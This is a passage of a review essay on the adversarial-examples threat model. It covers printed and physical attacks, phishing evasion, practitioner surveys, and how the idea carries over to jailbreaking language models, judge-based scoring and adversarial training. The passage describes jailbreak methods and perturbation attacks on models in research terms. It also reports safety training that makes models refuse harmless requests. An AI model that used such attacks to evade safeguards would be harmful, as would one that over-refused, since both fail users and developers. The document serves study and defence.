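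### The ball as a minimal requirement

In the most common defence of the norm-ball rules, researchers accept that real attackers have more freedom. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, call the threat model "highly limited". They argue that robustness inside the ball doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks, but that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Mangal and colleagues likewise call robustness in the ball a minimal requirement for using a model where security is critical. Khan and colleagues still make this argument in November 2026, writing that a model that fails against the fast gradient sign method is not robust in any meaningful sense.

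The logic is sound when the real attacker can do everything the norm-ball attacker can. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can make any change that leaves the picture recognisable, including nearly all small ones. If that person also has the filter's weights and uploads the file directly, an attack that succeeds within the norm ball will also work in practice.

Many attackers have less control than the norm-ball model assumes. Someone who alters a stop sign can't set the pixel values that the car's camera records. The attacker in the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues could add keywords but not safely remove them, so a detector might misclassify some points in a ball around a malicious file and still catch every working version of the malware. Someone who doesn't know the model may never find the perturbation that would fool it.

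The norm-ball model can make the attacker both too weak and too strong. A malware author can rewrite and encrypt a whole program, which a small ball forbids. The author can't delete the part that does the damage, though a ball may allow that change. Robust accuracy could therefore be higher or lower than the classifier's accuracy against that author. The two faults don't cancel out, because blocking impossible attacks doesn't stop the possible ones.

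Even where security requires robustness within the norm ball, researchers should not necessarily optimise for it. A model that is safe against an attacker with more freedom is also safe in the ball, but improving a model's robustness in the ball may bring it no closer to being safe outside. For example, an L∞-trained MNIST network failed completely when attackers changed only the background, although L2 training on ImageNet-100 did help against several other attacks.

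If a model must meet a condition to be secure, that is a good reason to test for the condition and to distrust models that fail. Training a model to meet it needs separate evidence that the training helps against the attacks people expect, and that evidence differs between datasets and norms. The training also can't protect against other kinds of attack. For example, Zhao notes that adversarial training may leave a backdoor in place if an attacker has planted one in the training data.

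### Mangal and colleagues' case for provable robustness

Mangal and colleagues offer a further reason to keep the norm ball, which is that it can be defined exactly in one line. To prove that a classifier is stable, researchers need an exact description of the inputs on which it should be stable. Nobody can write down the set of all images that show the same cat, and attackers may be able to fool a learned measure of similarity.

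*An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* compares such reasoning to looking for a lost key only under the streetlight. That is too harsh, since a proof about a limited set is worth having if some attacks fall inside it. But the same reasoning supports studying any set that researchers can define exactly, including a range of rotation angles, so a researcher who accepts it could spend less time on pixel changes and more on other such sets.

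Mangal and colleagues also connect robustness to the safety of whole machines. In studies of systems controlled by cameras, researchers could prove stronger safety guarantees when the vision model was more accurate. Models trained for robustness also tended to be more accurate on the inputs where their predictions were stable. A machine could therefore rely on the camera only when the prediction is stable. These findings are weaker evidence that robust training makes the machine safer overall, because such training often lowers the accuracy that the guarantees depend on.

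They prove that an attacker limited to ε can't change an answer from a deployed system that answers only when it can certify its prediction. The original image is at most ε from the one the system receives, so a certificate for the received image also covers the original.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users will take a certificate to mean more than this. An attacker who ignores the limit can move an image well into the region of a wrong class. If ε is 0.5, for example, a large change might put a picture of a cat 0.6 inside the region that the model labels "dog". The system would then correctly certify that its wrong answer is stable. A certificate alone therefore can't show that an input is clean or that its label is right. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certificates learn where not to search, and they recommend showing certificates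 only to trusted users.

The warning is compatible with the theorem, because it is about relying in practice on the theorem's assumption that the attacker stays within ε.

### Small perturbations as basic science

Many researchers would still study small perturbations even if no attacker ever used them. Gilmer and colleagues suggest presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security, since errors found by an optimisation procedure are still worth removing. In a footnote, Goodfellow adds that this basic research may later help with realistic threats. He had taken a similar position a few months earlier in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, which describes the L∞ rules as a simplified task chosen because it is easier to benchmark.

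Carlini and colleagues give a scientific reason to measure robustness. Image classifiers can match or beat people on ordinary test images, yet perturbations can push their accuracy below random guessing. Robust accuracy therefore measures a difference between machine and human vision that clean accuracy misses. This reason applies even without a realistic attacker, but researchers still need exact rules, because without them nobody could show that a claimed defence had failed.

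Treating adversarial examples as evidence of a defect in machine vision requires label constancy. If a perturbation would also change people's answers, a model that changes its answer is not showing such a defect, and evidence from CIFAR-10 suggests that some attacks at 8/255 do change what people see. A forum post, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, suggests that the topic is popular because the problem fits in one short equation and requires no knowledge of spam, malware or any other application.

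In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network classified the image as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower estimates, but even the most robust were far above the estimate for photographs.

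They conclude that networks confidently label vast numbers of images that people would not label that way, and they call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for aligning AI with human intentions. The high dimension may partly be another measure of the vulnerability it is meant to explain, which makes the correlation between them less surprising. An ordinary network needs only a small change to become confident about a noise image, so the resulting images keep almost all of the original noise and vary in almost every direction. A robust network requires larger changes, which replace more of the noise.

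Other recent papers defend the norm ball by comparing it with the problems that have replaced it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say that the problem of small perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade, but that researchers at least knew what counted as an attack and how to measure success. They think the newer problems, most of them about language models, lack this clarity. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly credits fixed attack settings and public leaderboards with making results comparable.

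Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for research on attacks, which are to expose real vulnerabilities and to advance scientific understanding. They ask researchers to state which one each paper serves. For scientific work, they recommend narrow, formal problems like the norm ball. They also present the opposing view that the field has moved from toy problems to real attackers, whose behaviour is harder to define.

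Their main argument for formal problems is that researchers who can't solve them have little hope of solving broader ones. This is persuasive for a model that has to resist every attack by itself, but a deployed system doesn't have to rely on its model alone. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a voice assistant can alert its owner when it receives a command, and that a phone can check the depth of a face as well as its picture. These measures can stop some attacks even if the classifier remains easy to fool, so securing a particular product may be easier than solving the norm-ball problem.

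## Attacks on real systems and surveys of practitioners

Researchers have attacked cameras, cars and ad-blockers, examined web pages that criminals built, and asked practitioners what they have seen. This evidence is more direct than arguments from scenarios, which rely on guesses about what attackers will do. The demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not that anyone uses it. The criminals' pages show what some attackers do, and the surveys cover only the attacks that somebody noticed.

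### Photographing a printed perturbation

Under the standard threat model, the attacker sets the pixel values of the classifier's input directly. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) dropped that assumption. They perturbed ImageNet images by up to 16 brightness steps, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and gave the cropped photographs to the network. They knew the network's weights but made no allowance for the printer or the camera.

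They compared the fast gradient sign method with two attacks that take many small steps. One of these moves away from the correct label, and the other moves towards the class that the network considers least likely. The results at a budget of 16 steps, with 102 random images per attack, were:

| Attack | Accuracy on attacked files | Accuracy on photographs of them | Accuracy on photographs of the originals | Successful attacks that photography undid |
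|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Many steps, away from the correct label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The attack that worked best on the digital files worked worst once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many small steps produce a pattern that depends on exact pixel values, which a camera does not preserve. In separate tests, blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80 or 90% of such attacks, while changes in brightness and contrast had little effect. Choosing only images on which the digital attack had succeeded with high confidence didn't help the attacks survive photography. On those images, photography undid 87.5% of the least-likely-class attack's successes.

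Perturbations inside the ball can still fool a classifier after the image is printed and photographed, but an attack's success on the digital file is a poor predictor of its success on the printed image. With a budget of only 2 steps, the fast gradient sign method lowered accuracy on photographs from 65.7% to 54.5%.

### Printed ballots

A decade later, in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) compared attacks in several norms after printing. In their scenario, the attacker has broken into a ballot-printing company and adds faint noise to the blank bubble beside one candidate's name, so that a machine-learning scanner reads it as filled. They assume the attacker has the model's weights, because US voting-equipment standards forbid manufacturers from keeping their specifications proprietary. The models they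 attacked are not used in US elections.

Suppose that 51% of voters choose candidate B, 49% choose A, and officials discard any ballot with two votes. Noise beside A's name changes nothing on a ballot for A but cancels a ballot for B. If the noise works every time, the attacker needs it on about 3.9% of all ballots to erase B's two-point lead, since 51% of 3.9% is 2%.

Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned 144,000 attacked images of bubbles, half originally blank and half filled, to find out how often the attack works. Six election-security experts had voted on how much noise would go unnoticed under each norm, settling on 16/255 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 20 for L1. Each cell below gives accuracy on the digital images, then on the printed and scanned ones.

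| Model | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 50% → 58% | 50% → 55% | 50% → 60% |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 0% → 100% | 0% → 95% | 50% → 71% |
| ResNet-20 (convolutional) | 0% → 100% | 0% → 99% | 0% → 97% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 50% → 54% | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% |

A score of 50% often means that the model classified every bubble as filled, getting the filled ones right and the blank ones wrong. This attacker needs nothing more, so such a score is not necessarily a sign of partial defence. On that reading, the attack on the transformer remained almost fully effective after printing, while the attack on ResNet-20 lost almost all of its effect.

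L1 attacks did the most damage after printing on three of the four models, although on ResNet-20 that damage was negligible. The total amount of change to the image doesn't explain this, because each image has 2,000 pixels, so an L∞ attack at 16/255 can make changes that add up to 125, over six times the L1 budget. Larger changes to fewer pixels may survive printing better, but only up to a point, since attacks that changed a single pixel had almost no effect once printed. Kamal and colleagues also tried three standard measures of how faithfully the printer had reproduced the noise, and none predicted which attacks would work.

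The scanned images also passed through a network trained to remove printing noise. The attacks were standard digital ones that did not account for the printer or the denoising network. Because they were not adaptive, ResNet-20's 97% is weak evidence of safety.

### Road signs and commercial cars

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, did allow for the camera when they designed their attack on road signs. They looked for one perturbation δ that would work in many photographs of the same sign:

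$$\min_\delta\;\lambda\,\|M\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)+\mathbb{E}_i\,L\big(\theta,\;x_i+T_i(M\delta),\;y^*\big).$$

Here the x_i are photographs of the sign from different distances and angles, some with artificial changes in brightness and position, and y* is the wrong label the attacker wants. The mask M confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, T_i fits it to the sign's position in each photograph, and the NPS term penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The objective penalises the norm of the change but doesn't set a fixed budget for it.

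Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A classifier they had trained on US road signs classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The stickers are easy to see, but they were shaped to look like graffiti so that people would ignore them. The researchers also noted that a camera may not register a very small perturbation.

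Their classifiers received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car first has to find the sign in the scene. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), another group soon found that the stickers did not fool the best object detectors of the time. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that its printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system on the road.

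Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how general such results are by trying published attacks that hide a sign from the detector on four car models from best-selling US brands, without access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign, substitute model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, consistent with the other two working every time, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor reproduction is unlikely to explain the difference, because the reproduced attacks did about as well as the published versions, or better, on the original academic models.

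A more likely reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it. An attacker who wants to hide the sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack works 90% of the time at each, independently, the sign stays hidden throughout in only 35% of approaches. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. With a 10% chance at each of ten moments, that attacker succeeds 65% of the time.

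These results mean that robust accuracy alone cannot establish whether a car is safe. Robust accuracy measures errors on single images, and a system with a given error rate could be safe or unsafe, depending on what the attacker wants and how the car combines its detections.

### Ad-blockers

Ad-blockers fit the standard rules much better. Most recognise advertisements from web addresses and page code, so publishers disguise the code. Facebook kept scrambling the code behind its "Sponsored" label without changing how the label looked. Some developers responded with ad-blockers that examine the page as the user sees it. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) attacked seven such detectors, including two that imitated a project by the makers of Adblock Plus, and reported a 100% success rate.

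They offer this case as a reply to Gilmer and colleagues, who had found no convincing example of an attacker bound by the norm-ball rules. An advertising network has to show a particular advertisement and can't keep drawing new ones until one gets through. The ad-blocker runs on the user's own computer, so anyone can download it and study the model. The attacker supplies a digital file, with no camera in between, and doesn't want the user to notice anything odd.

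The detector may see a screenshot that includes other people's content, so Tramèr and colleagues computed a single perturbation that worked on nearly every combination of website and advertisement. They also made the ad-blocker hide one Facebook user's post by putting a perturbed picture in another user's post.

This is probably the best example of a realistic attacker who would use small perturbations. Even here, the attacker can make changes outside the norm ball. Users never see the original advertisement, so a publisher could also change it visibly, as the pirates who stream boxing matches do. The researchers created these attacks themselves. Publishers were disguising page code, and would have a reason to perturb pictures only if visual ad-blockers made that stop working.

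### Phishing pages that criminals made

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues obtained data from a security company whose deployed detector uses deep learning to recognise such pages. In July 2022 the detector flagged some 9,000 pages as uncertain and passed them to human experts. The great majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers took 100 of the remaining pages, and two members of the team tried to work out what had made each one hard for the detector to classify.

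| Technique | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined techniques. Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used gradients. Of these techniques, background patterns are perhaps the most similar to a computed perturbation, but they were visible.

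The evidence against the norm ball is stronger than the evidence that real attackers don't compute gradients. Nobody can tell from a finished page how its maker designed it, and Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't prove that real attackers never compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also points out that attackers can find small perturbations without gradients. The evidence against the norm ball doesn't depend on the attacker's method, because blurring a logo or deleting a company's name is a large change in any norm.

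The sample is also limited to one company, one month and one type of detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, describe the 9,000 pages as ones that the detector missed, but Apruzzese and colleagues say in their own slides only that the detector was uncertain about them. If a perturbation had made the detector confident that a page was harmless, that page would not have been among the uncertain cases. The sample was therefore likely to miss the most successful attacks, including any that used gradients.

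Phishers can change a page only so far, because it still has to fool people. Yuan and colleagues measured this limit in two studies with 470 participants in total, using pages altered to evade a detector they had built. People recognised 83 to 87% of the pages with added typing errors as phishing, but only 46 to 57% of those with a new background image. A typing error changes far fewer pixels than a new background, so it would be the smaller change under a norm, even though people recognised more of the pages with typing errors as phishing.

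Attackers can also keep a classifier from seeing the phishing page, in which case its robustness doesn't help. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing messages that recipients at five companies reported over ten months, after the messages had passed every security layer. To analyse them, they had to build a tool that gets around cloaking, which sites use to hide phishing pages from automated scanners.

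Many deployed systems are also hard to attack with gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that rely on many attempts, and the system responds with a delay, so an attacker may never learn which message triggered it.

### Incident records

In 2022 or early 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper on network intrusion detection, repeated that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it is not an independent check.

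Incident records are a poor way to detect this kind of attack. A successful evasion looks like an ordinary mistake by the model, if anyone notices it, and a company that discovers one has little reason to publish it. The lack of reports is good evidence that such attacks have not caused many conspicuous disasters, but much weaker evidence that they don't happen.

It is also weak evidence about future attacks. An attacker who can get past a detector by blurring a logo has no reason to learn about gradients. If developers fix the weaknesses that are easy to exploit, perturbations may become worth the effort, as they might for publishers facing visual ad-blockers. Defenders can reasonably deal with the easy attacks first, but they can't assume that attackers will never use harder ones.

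### What practitioners report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. They asked which single attack on machine learning would hurt the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and six chose theft of the model. Two chose adversarial examples. None chose adversarial examples in the physical world, which Kumar and colleagues suggest is because the organisations did not make things like cars or drones. One security analyst said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" next to phishing and malware.

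In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, and 24 (17.3%) said yes. When these people described what had happened, only five answers clearly concerned attacks on machine learning. Two involved poisoning and three involved evasion, meaning inputs that cause a trained model to err. The rest were mostly data breaches, conventional attacks, or answers too vague to classify.

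Two of the three evasion cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the third, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. So one of the 139 respondents described a clearly deliberate evasion, and it resembles the padded messages of 2004 more than a perturbed photograph. Another respondent, answering a different question, described users who tested comments to see what would trigger a spam filter and shared what they learned.

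Respondents who thought evasion irrelevant to their work most often said that outsiders had no access to the data the model receives. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, then measured access in a survey of 271 practitioners. Outsiders could submit inputs in 34.6% of cases, but they could also obtain the model itself, as a white-box attack requires, in only 4.1%.

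The later survey also covered how many queries outsiders could make. Of eleven published black-box attacks, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues take this as a mismatch between research and practice, but systems that allow more queries are also open to these attacks, and about 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000 or set no limit. The white-box assumption is much further from practice than the query counts.

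Both surveys rely on what respondents know about their own systems. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites earlier interviews in which practitioners had little awareness of such threats because their employers put functionality ahead of security. Respondents who aren't looking for attacks will under-report them. This affects the access figures less, but those figures omit leaked models and substitute models that an attacker trains independently.

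### Official guidance

Official documents differ on whether a perturbation has to be small. The EU's AI Act uses "adversarial example" in the broad sense. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and sets no norm or budget. Grosse and colleagues consider the words "where appropriate" crucial because their survey showed that outsiders' access varies widely between systems.

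The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a definition closer to the narrow sense. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning defines adversarial examples as inputs whose classification an attacker can change with only minimal perturbation, and discusses adversarial training and randomised smoothing among the defences. But the real cases in its 2025 edition look quite different, and include the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues studied and more than 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me's face-verification service in the second half of 2020, in which people wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of someone else.

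## The definition applied to language models

NIST's definition of an adversarial example requires a minimal perturbation, which is hard to identify in text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and write their answers one token at a time. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce the forbidden content anyway. Jailbreaks are adversarial examples in the broad sense, but few of the norm-ball rules apply to them.

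### Distance between texts

The numbers assigned to tokens are arbitrary labels. Token 500 is no closer in meaning to token 501 than to token 9,000, so L2 and L∞ distances between token numbers are meaningless. Researchers can count edits instead, much as L0 counts changed pixels. The smallest change is then one whole edit, and the number of possible changed prompts grows very fast with the number of edits. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 ways to replace one token of a 20-token prompt and about 195 billion ways to replace two.

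*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that readers can perceive any change to a text. A small edit can also change its meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give the example of comparing someone to a winter's day instead of a summer's day. But a line full of misspellings can be many edits from the original and still mean the same thing.

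Morris and colleagues proposed replacing the norm with constraints on meaning, grammar, overlap with the original, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. They then checked two published attacks that swap words for supposed synonyms. People rated how well the meaning was preserved on a scale from 1 to 5, and the attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the 4 that Morris and colleagues required. In one film review, an attack replaced "riveting" with "baffling". This counted as a success because the classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, even though negative was the correct answer for the altered review.

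When Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints on one of the attacks to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Training on the original attack's examples lowered the classifier's accuracy, but training on the stricter attack's examples did not. This would be expected if the original attack had changed many examples so much that their labels were no longer correct.

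Other studies also found that label constancy often fails for text. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), raters tended to disagree that the substituted words kept the meaning, whichever attack had chosen them. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people editing texts by hand fooled a classifier about half the time, but only 58% of those successful edits kept the original sentiment. Participants in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) recognised 60.3% of altered texts as altered.

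Even a perfect measure of meaning would not suit every task. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a sentence but changes the correct answer if the task is to tell modern English from early modern English.

### An attacker with no starting point

These studies began with a text that had a correct label, but someone who uses a chatbot writes the whole prompt, so there is no original to stay near. Rando and colleagues trace the difference to what each system has to guarantee. Replacing a cat picture with a dog picture is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, because the correct label changes too. But a chatbot should never produce certain content, whatever the prompt.

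Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, call the first goal label invariance and the second output safety. If h equals 1 for harmful text and 0 for any other, the two conditions are

$$f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for all }\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad h(f(x))=0\ \text{ for all texts }x.$$

The second condition contains no norm, budget or true label. It also has to hold for every answer the model might produce, because a language model's output is usually partly random.

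| Norm-ball assumption | Classifying a text | Keeping a chatbot's output safe |
|---|---|---|
| The start is a random test image | A random test text | The attacker writes the prompt |
| Only changes in the ball are allowed | A few edits or word swaps | Any text the system accepts |
| The true label stays constant | One word can change it | Not needed, since the output is what matters |
| The attacker knows the model and moves last | Varies between studies | Possible for models with public weights, rarely for others |
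| The attacker sets the input values | Chooses tokens, not arbitrary numbers | The same, and the developer may add text or filters |
| Any wrong label counts | The same | The output has to break a policy |

Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. This would make the threat model pointless in image classification, because an attacker could train the classifier to be wrong. It makes more sense for a language model with public weights, if the developer wants to prevent people from getting dangerous knowledge from the model.

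### Labels, scores and certificates

Without a labelled original nearby, a program can't score an attack by copying the original's label. Papers also can't report a figure such as "74% at L∞ 8/255", from which a reader can see what the attacker was allowed to do.

It is also harder to check whether a test was strong enough. An image classifier's accuracy should fall to zero when the budget is unlimited, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, by Leo Schwinn and colleagues, explains that this check doesn't carry over to language models because attacks on them already have an unlimited budget, yet in early 2025 automated attacks still often failed without considerable human effort. A failed attack could therefore mean that the model was safe or that the search was poor. Searching is difficult because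 the step that turns text into tokens has no gradient, as *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) notes.

Certificates are still possible for language models, but only in a limited form. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) measures the certified radius in token edits. Its method classifies many copies of a prompt, each keeping only a random selection of the meaningful tokens, and takes a majority vote. If a prompt has 20 such tokens and each copy keeps five, one replaced token appears in a quarter of the copies, so it can't overturn a majority of more than 75%. Two replaced tokens appear in about 45% of the copies, so the majority has to exceed 95%. Three appear in 60%, which is enough to overturn even a unanimous vote.

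A guarantee against two replacements is useful if an attacker has to start from a particular text, but it offers little protection against someone who can write a different prompt.

### Judging the output

Researchers now usually take a list of requests that a model should refuse, attack the model with each, and report the share that produced forbidden content. To decide which outputs count, they searched for stock refusal phrases in early studies and have mostly used another language model as the judge in later ones.

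Rando and colleagues describe several problems with judging an attack by whether the model's output is harmful. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether dangerous-sounding instructions would work. Many evaluations count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker. If a defence filters outputs with a model similar to the judge, both will miss the same harmful outputs, and the defence will look better than it is. A model that repeats a harmful passage the user supplied has produced harmful text, but the user has gained nothing.

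Schwinn and colleagues add that benchmarks often merge different policies into one score. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although not every developer trains its models to avoid it. The score then depends on both how well a model withstands attacks and what its developer wanted it to do.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels, covering five kinds of attack on four models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. This result understates their overall accuracy, because people labelled only outputs that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. The result still shows that a positive verdict, which is what reported success rates count, is weak evidence of harm.

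The paper proposes multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirm. A reported 80% becomes 40% if half the positive verdicts are wrong. False alarms also become more likely when a test generates many answers to each request. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless answers is 63%. The human labels are also limited, because the raters counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work.

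The measured success rate of jailbreaks can be too low if the search is poor or too high if the judge is lenient. It therefore does not bound the true rate in either direction, whereas measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

Measuring how much a defence reduces a chatbot's usefulness is also harder than measuring a classifier's clean accuracy. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, and no fixed test covers everything people use a chatbot for. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a result.

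The problem is smaller when the forbidden result is an action. If an AI agent must not send an email without permission, a program can check whether it did.

### Where the ball survives

Many language models also accept pictures, and a norm ball is easy to define for pictures because they consist of pixel values. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) that perturbing a picture could make such models produce content they would normally refuse to write. But the norm ball limits a real attacker only if the picture has to look like a particular original. A user who can upload any picture is unconstrained, like a user who can write any prompt.

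The ball is more common in training. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it can process. Embeddings do have gradients and distances. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, put a small ball around the embedding of every token in a harmful request x. They look for the perturbation that makes a chosen harmful answer ŷ most likely:

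$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{for each token }i}\ \log f_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta\big).$$

Here E(x) is the list of embeddings and f_θ gives the probability of an answer. They then adjust the weights θ to solve

$$\min_\theta\;-\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)-\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log f_\theta(y'\mid x')\big].$$

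The first term makes the refusal y more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The last term uses ordinary questions x′ with good answers y′, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

This is close to the nested problem of Mądry and colleagues, but the ball has a different purpose. Its radius is 5 to 10% of the average length of an embedding. Unrelated vectors of equal length are typically about 1.4 lengths apart, so most balls probably contain no other token's embedding. The perturbed inputs usually don't correspond to any text, so the question of whether their meaning has changed doesn't arise. The trainer decides that the model should refuse. The ball also doesn't describe what a user could do, because a user can't set embeddings directly.

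The main benefit of perturbing embeddings during training is speed. An earlier method that searched for actual text needed about 299 times as much computation. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that models trained on perturbed embeddings resisted attacks made of real text. Larger norm balls made the models more robust but less useful.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) reports results for six models. In the table below, the middle columns show each model's average over six kinds of attack. The last two columns show how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model.

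| Model | Attack success before | After | Win rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60% | 8% | 77% | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 5% | 91% | 16% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21% | 12% | 87% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 2% | 86% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 13% | 91% | 77% |
| Gemma-2B | 22% | 6% | 64% | 42% |

The training made every model safer and less useful, and some lost much more usefulness than others. After training, these attacks almost never worked on Mistral, but its answers were usually worse than the reference model's.

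Fu and Wang also tried to explain why perturbing embeddings helps against real text. For a simplified model with fixed embeddings, they proved an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the radius grows. But the bound includes a constant that doesn't shrink, and the inputs in their theory are lists of numbers that an attacker perturbs within a second ball. The proof therefore doesn't account for text being discrete, which is why the result is surprising.

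Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations, the numbers that a model computes in its inner layers. Researchers still use it in 2026, but without an agreed limit on the size of the perturbation. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) limits the L2 length to 6.0, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) to 2.0, for different models and layers. Neither figure is a claim about security, so the lack of a standard matters less than it would for a benchmark. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) uses the same technique to make a model's answers consistent across rewordings of a question. Rewording doesn't change the correct answer, so the original idea of stability applies again.

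Hu and colleagues removed the radius and limited the perturbation only by the number of steps. They argue that earlier training covered the area around each request well but included too few different requests, so models could still fail on natural rewordings. They used another kind of language model to generate varied requests and perturbed the embeddings of each. On one Llama 3 model, at least one attack succeeded for 88% of test requests after embedding training alone and for 36% with the varied requests added.

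These rates rely on StrongREJECT's scoring, so the true figures may be lower. Both versions of the training also reduced the model's score from 0.66 to 0.46 on a test of whether it answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, while its general knowledge barely changed.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the method's perturbation of embeddings unchanged but gives more weight to the examples on which the model performs worst.

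### Preparation or delay

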